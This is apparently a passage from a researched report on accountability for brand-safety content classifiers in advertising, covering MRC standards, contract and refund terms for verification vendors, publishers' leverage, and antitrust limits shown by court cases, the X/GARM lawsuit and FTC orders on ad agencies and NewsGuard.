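Buyers can also prompt new standards. Ben Hovaness, an executive at the Omnicom agency OMD, had spent years collecting large platforms' descriptions of how their ad auctions work. In 2023 he asked the MRC to create a standard for such disclosures, according to AdExchanger's *The MRC Wants Ad Tech To Get Honest*. A working group started in May 2024 and had more than 70 member companies by that October (Bürgi, 2024, *Omnicom Media Group Helps to Push for Ad-Auction Clarity and Standards*). The final version of the standard came out in January 2026.

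The Media Rating Council's standards for digital advertising auctions, summarised in *MRC Issues Final Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026), require operators to disclose how they pick winners, set prices and change their rules, but leave the design of the auction to them. A standard for classifiers could similarly require vendors to publish error rates without telling them how to build their models.

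Omnicom's initiative produced a standard in about three years, but compliance is voluntary, and each platform still has to agree to be audited against it. Google declined to help draft the standard. AdExchanger lists Amazon as absent from the working group, but MediaPost's *An Industry Push For Ad Auction Transparency Standards*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, lists it as a member. Hovaness urged large brands to press the platforms, since adoption depends on advertisers' interest.

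### Terms to put in a contract

P&G found that one of its agencies was profiting by holding on to money meant for buying ads. Pritchard was angry until he read the contract, which allowed it. P&G then began rewriting its agency contracts to make all transactions subject to audit.

The Media Rating Council's July 2026 guidance suggests questions for customers to ask about a vendor's AI. Besides accuracy and retraining, a customer can ask which results come from direct observation and which from a model, who can see the customer's data, and whether the vendor trains models on that data. Oral answers given in a sales meeting are hard to enforce, so buyers should get the answers in writing and attach them to the contract. IAS once told CESP that its page analysis had no limits. A vendor would probably give a more detailed answer if it owed refunds when the answer proved false.

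The guidance also lists existing MRC requirements that support several of the terms a buyer might want.

| Subject | What the buyer could require | Support in the MRC's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Content-level accreditation for each format, language and device bought | Customers should ask whether the MRC has accredited the process |
| Error rates | Rates of missed unsafe content and wrongly blocked content, with sample sizes | Services must disclose error rates or confidence intervals |
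| Records | Each page's address, rating and time of analysis, plus a saved copy, for 90 days | Services need auditable evidence for automated conclusions |
| Model changes | Notice of new models and their measured effect on ratings | Services must quantify material changes and promptly report errors and fixes |
| Audit | A right to test the live service and share the results | Customers should ask what problems outside reviewers found |
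| Refunds | Money back if either error rate exceeds an agreed limit | None |
| Appeals | A decision within hours when a publisher disputes a rating | Services need a process for finding and correcting inaccuracies |

The MRC's requirements apply only to the services it audits, and they don't include the 90 days or the publisher's right to appeal. But an accredited vendor would find it hard to argue that it can't supply error rates or evidence for its ratings. Digiday's *Should marketers ask harder questions* quotes a DoubleVerify spokesperson encouraging advertisers to review the company's data independently, which should make a right to audit easier to negotiate.

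The accreditation clause should list the formats the advertiser is buying, since accreditation can exclude some formats. Zefr's, for example, excludes YouTube Shorts. Reports could also label what is accredited, as Google's reports do for ad metrics. Google's *Media Rating Council (MRC) accredited metrics* explains that a metric without a note is not accredited.

Refunds for a vendor's errors need careful design. Suppose an advertiser buys 100 million impressions for $500,000, or $5 per thousand, and pays a vendor $7,000, or seven cents per thousand, to check them. If the vendor misses 1 million impressions on unsafe pages, refunding its fee for those impressions returns $70, although the advertiser paid $5,000 for the space. If the vendor had to repay the full $5,000, it would lose most of its fee and would probably raise its price. Refunding the whole $7,000 when the error rate exceeds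 a limit is simpler and still gives the vendor a reason to avoid errors.

The contract also has to specify how to measure a breach. Suppose it allows at most 20% of flags to be wrong, and an auditor finds that 23% of 400 randomly chosen flags are wrong. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the true rate could be below 20%. A result of 25% would be clearer evidence of a breach.

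An advertiser that buys verification through a demand-side platform may need the same terms in its contract with the platform. The advertiser should also require the vendor to adopt the MRC's new AI standards once they are final. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first draft is due in the first quarter of 2027 and a second phase by the middle of that year.

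### Do buyers care about accuracy?

Terms like these will improve classifiers only if buyers care enough about accuracy to negotiate for it, can tell whether they are getting it, can switch vendors, and lose money when a classifier is wrong.

The usual evidence that advertisers care about safe placement is a survey in *Is Your Brand Protected?* (Johnson, Voorhees and Khodakarami, 2023), in which executives said they would pay a premium of about 50% for it. Marketing Dive interprets the figures differently, reporting that 58% of senior executives and 47% of managers would pay some premium. The 50% figure is probably right, since it comes from the journal's own summary, but the question was hypothetical. On ads that cost $5 per thousand impressions, a 50% premium would be $2.50, about 36 times DoubleVerify's average fee.

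The gap may mean advertisers don't believe any vendor can guarantee safety, or that it is easy to be generous in a survey. The researchers also interviewed advertising professionals and found that companies mostly checked placements ad hoc and assigned the job to no one. In an older Digiday survey, only 16% of brands called brand safety a major concern.

An advertiser can also want safe placement without wanting an accurate classifier. One that cared only about avoiding embarrassment would be satisfied with a tool that approved only recipes and weather forecasts, even if the tool rejected many good articles.

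### Can they see errors and change vendors?

Buyers mostly can't see a classifier's errors at present. Their information comes largely from the vendor's own reports, and some brands learned where their ads had run only from Adalytics. Jay Friedman, chief executive of the agency Goodway Group, told Digiday that many companies think holding vendors accountable is "more trouble than it's worth". Page-level records would solve part of this problem, but someone would still have to spend time reading the pages.

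Advertisers can switch vendors on the open web but seldom do. DoubleVerify reports gross revenue retention above 95%, so the customers who left had supplied less than 5% of the previous period's advertiser revenue. Many customers may be satisfied, but Digiday found that marketers were asking harder questions and still seemed unlikely to drop their vendors. One marketer compared the tools to "very expensive insurance". An advertiser can put pressure on a vendor without leaving it, for example by giving a competitor part of the next campaign and checking a sample of both vendors' ratings.

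Changing vendors doesn't help when the platform runs the classifier itself. The MRC estimates that 80% of digital ad sales take place in closed auctions run by one major player (Coffee, 2025, *Advertisers push for transparency standards in ad sales*). An advertiser that distrusts Meta's own controls can add an outside vendor or stop advertising on Facebook. P&G could credibly threaten to leave because it had cut some of its media spending and concluded that those ads had been "largely ineffective" (MediaPost, *Media Client of the Year*). A small shop that gets most of its customers through Instagram is in a much weaker position.

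### Who pays for a wrongly blocked page?

The case for relying on buyers is weakest for wrongly blocked pages, because the publisher bears most of the cost. Suppose an advertiser would have paid a newspaper $5 per thousand impressions and can reach similar readers elsewhere for $5.10. A wrong flag costs the advertiser 10 cents per thousand. If the newspaper's next best offer is $4, it loses $1.

If an advertiser blocks too little, its ad may end up in a screenshot beside a racist page, but Digiday notes that marketers have faced no penalty for being too cautious. So even an advertiser with excellent information and several vendors to choose from would tend to accept too many false positives.

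In a survey of more than 1,000 chief executives and board directors by the marketing group Stagwell, 69% said companies overapply brand safety rules to the point of hurting media outlets and advertisers, according to a commentary in Fortune (2025). Stagwell promotes news advertising, so it had an interest in the result. The executives could also have their own companies' settings loosened, but agreeing with a survey statement doesn't commit them to doing so.

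Left to themselves, buyers will probably negotiate a limit on missed unsafe content but not on wrongful blocking, so publishers have to give them a reason to ask for both. A newspaper could show an advertiser which of its articles the vendor blocked last month, along with the price and results of ads on similar articles that were approved. This would be most persuasive to advertisers whose ads already perform well on the site, since they are losing customers they know how to reach.

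### What publishers can do themselves

Publishers that buy a vendor's service have somewhat more influence over the vendor. They could ask for a deadline for correcting errors and a named person to contact when a major story breaks. But publishers and the companies that sell ad space for them supplied less than a tenth of DoubleVerify's revenue in the last quarter of 2025. A publisher that cancels also can no longer see its ratings, though advertisers keep using them.

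A publisher may have more success asking a large advertiser to put the right of appeal in the advertiser's own contract with the vendor. The publisher might not be able to enforce a contract it hadn't signed, but the advertiser could, and the vendor would have more to lose by ignoring the advertiser.

A publisher can also offer its own labels, as DPG Media does, but it earns more when it rates its articles leniently. An outside auditor would therefore have to test the labels on a random sample and publish both error rates. AAM's Ethical AI certification would not be enough, because it does not test content labels. The publisher could also promise to rerun an ad free of charge if it appeared beside a wrongly labelled article.

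The advertiser would then have to put the site on its exceptions list, or the vendor's rating could still block the ad. Few advertisers will want to do this for hundreds of local newspapers, each with its own labels, so smaller publishers would need a shared labelling system.

Trade bodies could run such a system and also pool evidence. If one newspaper checks 20 randomly chosen flags and finds four wrong, its estimate that 20% of flags are wrong has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is too wide to persuade a vendor. If 50 similar newspapers each check 20 flags and together find the same share wrong, the margin falls to about 2.5 points.

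A trade body that includes vendors could require them to publish error rates as a condition of membership, much as the IAB required its members to register with TAG. But such a condition, or a joint refusal to deal with a vendor, could raise antitrust problems that a publisher negotiating alone would usually avoid.

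## Antitrust limits on shared standards

Publishers that agree with each other to stop dealing with a vendor may be breaking the law, even though a publisher that stops on its own is making an ordinary business decision. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies equally to advertisers, agencies and vendors, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

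Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most product standards under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The benefits can be large, because a standard lets buyers compare products they couldn't test themselves. But a standard also steers buyers away from products that don't meet it, and the people with the expertise to write it often work for competitors of the companies it will affect.

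### Gas burners, boilers and plastic pipe

Three Supreme Court cases show how a standard can become unlawful.

In the first, Radiant Burners twice failed to get the American Gas Association's seal of approval for its gas burner. The association's members included competing manufacturers and gas utilities. Radiant alleged that the tests were not objective and that the utilities refused to supply gas to burners without the seal. In 1961 the Court held that these allegations, if true, described an antitrust violation. Customers could have chosen a burner without the seal, but the utilities' refusal to supply gas would have made it useless to them.

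Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at a competitor was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped arrange an inquiry to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the committee's chairman drafted a reply that cast doubt on their safety. The competitor's salesmen used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

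The third case, Allied Tube, concerned the pipes that protect electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential electrical code, so they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote it and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic lost by four votes. The steel makers had followed the association's rules, but in 1988 the Court upheld a verdict against one of them. It acknowledged that private standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgment and the procedures stop interested members from skewing the result.

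An accreditor of content classifiers could make any of these mistakes by failing a vendor on vague criteria while its members refuse to buy unaccredited ratings, letting a competitor's employee interpret a rule, or letting one group pack a vote.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying body's standards and to their use in certification. A qualifying body that notifies the government in advance owes only actual damages if it loses an antitrust suit. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The Act does not protect the companies that take part. It is unclear whether the MRC would qualify, because it charges outsiders to join its working groups and bars journalists from them.

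### From X's lawsuit to the last of the six agencies

The advertising industry's shared categories faced a legal challenge in August 2024, when X sued the WFA and several large advertisers. X alleged that they had used GARM to organise a boycott that cost it billions of dollars. Two days later, the WFA closed GARM because it could not afford to fight the lawsuit, according to Fortune (2024). The WFA stayed open and promised to contest the case.

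The FTC became involved when Omnicom, the third-largest buyer of advertising for clients, sought to acquire the fourth-largest, Interpublic, for $13.5 billion. In June 2025 the FTC proposed to allow the deal if Omnicom accepted limits on how it chose where ads ran. It issued the final order that September. Marketing Dive reports that the final order added restrictions concerning journalistic standards and diversity programmes.

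In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued three more agency companies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, which settled the same day. One commissioner voted for the settlement and the other recused himself. Havas settled on similar terms in June. According to the FTC, Havas was the last of the "Big Six" agency companies to come under an order, and a federal court has since approved the settlement.

X did worse in court, where Judge Jane Boyle dismissed its case on 26 March 2026 and barred X from filing it again. She held that X had not shown the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. Simpson Thacher (2026), a law firm for one of the defendants, quotes her as writing that the only harm X alleged was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X". PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that she also found GARM had not controlled ad purchases or directed companies to avoid X.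 JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit* reports that a similar suit by the video platform Rumble also failed, though the court left Rumble free to try again.

X appealed but then dropped its claims and settled with the WFA on 29 July. The WFA said it would neither revive GARM nor create a similar programme (Sriram, 2026, *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*). The settlement means no appeal court will review Judge Boyle's reasoning in this case.

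Her ruling also doesn't settle whether the FTC was right, because a private plaintiff has to show that it suffered the right kind of injury and the FTC does not. The FTC also alleged a different harm. It argued that the agencies had deprived advertisers of competition between agencies, while X complained that it had lost customers for its advertising space.

### The FTC's theory

The six companies handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion that passed through US media buyers in 2023, or 52%, according to the FTC's *Complaint* (2026). The FTC accepts that brand safety matters to advertisers, and gives pornography and terrorism as examples of content they reasonably avoid. It objects that the agencies agreed on a common standard when they should have competed to offer the best one.

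Suppose one agency finds that ads beside political commentary sell as many shoes as ads elsewhere and cost 20% less. In a competitive market, it would buy those ads and publicize its results, and other agencies would have to follow or lose clients. If all six agencies have agreed that such pages are unfit for ads, none has a reason to look for these savings. Advertisers then pay more, and the publishers of the commentary lose income.

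The complaint quotes the agencies and their trade bodies. A vice president of the 4A's said in 2018 that "media agencies have to put competition aside" on brand safety. In 2019 a Publicis executive drafted a plan for the agencies to alert each other to content "to avoid and blacklist". In 2021 the head of GARM proposed adding "willfully misleading" content to the draft definition of misinformation and gave the conservative site Breitbart as an example. He also reminded the agencies of the first rule of Fight Club, which is not to talk about it.

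The strongest of this evidence concerns particular publishers. Competitors come much closer to a boycott when they tell each other which sites to avoid than when they publish a list of categories. The Breitbart exchange suggests that GARM's head had a target in mind when he proposed the wording. The FTC also alleges that conservative publishers' ad sales fell dramatically around the time GARM added the misinformation category. Even if they did, advertisers may have had other reasons to leave.

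The claim that competition disappeared is weaker. According to the complaint, in late 2019, a year after the first floor came out, Publicis executives were planning a brand safety guidebook with "a lot more action" than WPP's, which they wanted to show only to staff and clients. The FTC cites this plan as evidence that brand safety was a competitive matter, but it also suggests that the agencies were still competing. The suitability framework, which covered everything above the floor, also let each advertiser decide how much risk to accept.

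No court has tested this evidence. The agencies settled without admitting wrongdoing, and each had commercial reasons to do so. Omnicom, for example, needed approval for its merger. Its chief executive, John Wren, said the order reaffirmed a commitment to "neutral and unbiased advice". WPP made a nearly identical statement, and Dentsu said it complied with all applicable laws, according to MediaPost's *FTC* report on the settlement.

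### What the agencies may and may not do

The orders revolve around what they call "Covered Bases", which the FTC's *Decision and Order* on Omnicom defines in three parts:

- political or ideological viewpoints, including views on whether news is true or counts as misinformation
- adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party
- commitment to diversity, equity or inclusion

Fraudulent content is not included. An agency may not use lists or ratings of publishers on these bases to decide where clients' ads run, unless a client expressly tells it to. It also may not agree with third parties to direct spending on these bases, or encourage others to create lists that it isn't allowed to create itself.

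The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which binds WPP's media business, separately bars WPP from agreeing with a competing agency to limit business with a publisher over its news or its political or social commentary, whatever the reason. The order on Havas contains the same rule. The table applies the WPP order to some likely cases.

| What the agency does | Status |
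|---|---|
| Follows a client's express instruction to avoid sites the client considers misinformation | Allowed |
| Offers that client's list to another client | Forbidden |
| Applies its own misinformation list to every client's ads | Forbidden |
| Agrees with a competitor not to buy ads beside a news site's war footage | Forbidden |
| Avoids fraudulent sites by default | Allowed |
| Avoids pages that a vendor rates as violent by default | Apparently allowed, because violence is not a viewpoint |

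The agencies must file a report every year for five years, including the number of times each publisher appears on exclusion lists that clients requested on the basis of political ideology. Omnicom and WPP must also each pay a monitor who is approved by FTC staff and can receive complaints from outsiders. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Havas Media Group USA* (2026) requires a compliance officer and annual staff training instead of a monitor. All three orders last ten years.

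The FTC announced that the April orders would prevent agreements to "set common brand safety standards". The operative rules in the WPP order are narrower and do not mention, for example, an agreement on which file-sharing sites carry pirated films.

However, the order covers political viewpoints expressed "in any content or by any person", which, read literally, includes a terrorist group's manifesto. In its complaint, the FTC treats avoiding terrorist recruitment sites as legitimate, so it presumably would not enforce the order that way. But an advertising agency's lawyers might still prefer to have every client ask in writing for such content to be excluded.

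### Public Knowledge's objections

Public Knowledge criticised the order on Omnicom when the FTC first proposed it, arguing in *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* that the FTC had misunderstood how agencies work. Advertisers decide where their ads run, and the industry's standard contract gives them control over brand safety. Public Knowledge also found little concrete evidence of coordination, and noted that the FTC's sources included a congressional committee's reports and Elon Musk's lawsuits.

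Public Knowledge wrote this before the FTC published the agencies' emails in April 2026, and its argument about evidence is weaker now. Its argument about who decides is only partly right, because many clients presumably accept the agency's default list even when a contract gives them the final say. According to the FTC's complaint, Publicis had a "global exclusion list" through which it could activate ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites for reliability.

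The group's practical objections have held up better. Advertisers now have to do more of the work of choosing exclusions, which will be hardest for those without specialist staff. The reports to the FTC could also expose advertisers to political attack. An advertiser may decide not to request exclusions that the order allows if it knows its agency must count them for the FTC.

Supporters read the proposed order more narrowly. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued in a comment that the order prohibited only collusion with other firms and ready-made exclusion lists. The final order seems broader. An agency now also breaks it by buying reliability ratings and applying them by default, even without consulting any competitor.

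### NewsGuard against the FTC

NewsGuard has the most reason to object. It rates news outlets on its own journalistic criteria, so an advertising agency bound by an order cannot use its ratings unless a client asks for them. In May 2025 the FTC demanded extensive records of NewsGuard's work since 2018. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages, then asked the FTC to withdraw the demand and sued in February 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

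NewsGuard argues that the FTC is punishing it for its journalism, in violation of the First Amendment. It points to statements by the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who wrote in November 2024 that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts". In March 2026 the FTC rejected the retaliation claim and refused to withdraw its demand. It dropped the demand in April, saying the settlements with WPP, Publicis and Dentsu had resolved the issue. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made its position worse, because more agencies now had to avoid its ratings.

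Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to suspend the restrictions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and a federal appeal court in Washington heard arguments on 6 October. The judges asked what harm the FTC's actions had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

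When the April settlements came out, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, said the company did not work with the agencies that had signed them. This is a good answer to a charge of collusion, but it makes it harder for NewsGuard to show that it lost existing business because of the settlements. The order on Omnicom may be better evidence of harm.

The free speech question remains open, and both sides have a plausible case. The government may stop competitors from colluding even if they collude by exchanging opinions. But the orders single out viewpoints and journalistic standards, and leave agencies free to use default lists based on violence or nudity. It is hard to see why the subject of a list would matter if the FTC were worried only about lost competition.

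### Accuracy and exclusion

Accrediting a classifier does not require anyone to agree on what is unfit for advertising. An auditor can report, for example, that a tool finds 90% of the videos that show a person being beaten and wrongly flags 2% of those that don't. Each advertiser can then decide whether to use the tool to avoid such videos. The report helps advertisers compare vendors, so it should increase competition.

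The existing scheme combines measurement with rules about which content to exclude. The MRC's 2018 supplement adopted the 4A's brand-safety floor, which the FTC now describes as the product of a conspiracy. YouTube's published error rate is based on GARM's floor, so it presumably includes misinformation.

The orders bind agencies, which are among the MRC's members, but not the MRC itself, Google or the verification vendors. If the MRC asked its members to approve a new definition of misinformation, an agency that voted for it might be entering an agreement its order forbids. Agencies might also have to avoid discussing with competitors which news coverage belongs on the brand safety floor. These limits and the closure of GARM may make the shared categories difficult to update.

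The MRC could reduce the problem without abandoning its standard. Google could publish YouTube's error rate for each category, so that advertisers could ignore any category they didn't care about. The MRC could describe the floor as test definitions and state that failing to meet them does not make content unfit for advertising. This would have a practical effect if members were also free to buy whatever they liked.

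### Designs that look safer

The case law and the orders suggest several features that would lower the risk, although none guarantees that a scheme is lawful.

If each vendor defines its own categories and the auditor tests whether it applies them accurately, competitors agree only on how to measure accuracy. But vendors can then set themselves easy targets. A common set of factual labels, such as whether a video shows alcohol, would limit this without requiring competitors to agree on who should advertise beside the video. The common set should probably leave out misinformation, because applying that label means judging a disputed claim.

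Any vendor should be able to apply for accreditation at a price that small companies can afford, and the criteria should be objective and public. A vendor that fails should get written reasons and an appeal. These measures would answer the complaint in *Radiant Burners*, whereas an accreditor with an unwritten minimum standard might struggle to answer it. To avoid a repeat of *Hydrolevel*, nobody who works for a competitor should decide a vendor's case or interpret a rule that affects it. Competitors here include platforms that rate their own content. A cap on each interest group's share of the votes would make it harder to pack a meeting.

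Members of a trade body should be free to buy ratings from vendors that lack accreditation. P&G's 2017 ultimatum carried relatively little antitrust risk because P&G acted alone. A trade body takes more risk when it makes certification a condition of membership, as the IAB did with TAG registration, especially if companies need to belong to do business.

One buying platform can require vendors to publish their error rates, and another can later decide to do the same. The antitrust risk arises if they agree on a shared deadline or promise each other to drop vendors that miss it. This limits how closely advertising can copy the way browser makers discipline certificate authorities. Each platform would have to decide for itself, using evidence that an accreditor or a public log makes available to all of them.

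Publishers should observe the same distinction. Fifty newspapers could pool their counts of wrongly flagged articles and publish the result with little risk. The risk would be much greater if they also exchanged current advertising prices or agreed to stop buying from the vendor with the worst record.

The organisers of a new scheme could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposal. The MRC's predecessor went through a similar review in 1964, but that review concerned audience ratings and doesn't show how the department would treat a standard on which news is fit for advertising. A favourable letter would not stop the FTC or a private plaintiff from suing.

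Much of this is inference, because no court has decided whether the agencies' common floor broke the law, or whether it should be treated as automatically illegal or judged under the rule of reason. Courts also haven't ruled on whether accrediting a tool against a shared floor is itself an agreement to exclude publishers. Judge Boyle's finding that GARM did not control purchases is encouraging for an accreditor that only measures, but a different judge, with evidence like the emails in the FTC's complaint, might reach a different conclusion about a shared standard.

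### Europe and Britain

European competition law sets similar limits. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access is available on fair terms. The guidelines treat a trade association's standard as a serious restriction if the association presses others not to sell products that fail it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published similar guidance the same year. Neither authority appears to have brought a case over a shared brand safety standard.

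The larger difference is over misinformation. The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation encourages platforms and advertising companies to stop funding disinformation, although signatories must still obey competition law. The FTC's orders restrict agencies' dealings with publishers in the United States. An international agency could therefore apply a list of disinformation sites by default to a French client's campaign in France, but would need the client's express instruction to use the same list for its American campaign.
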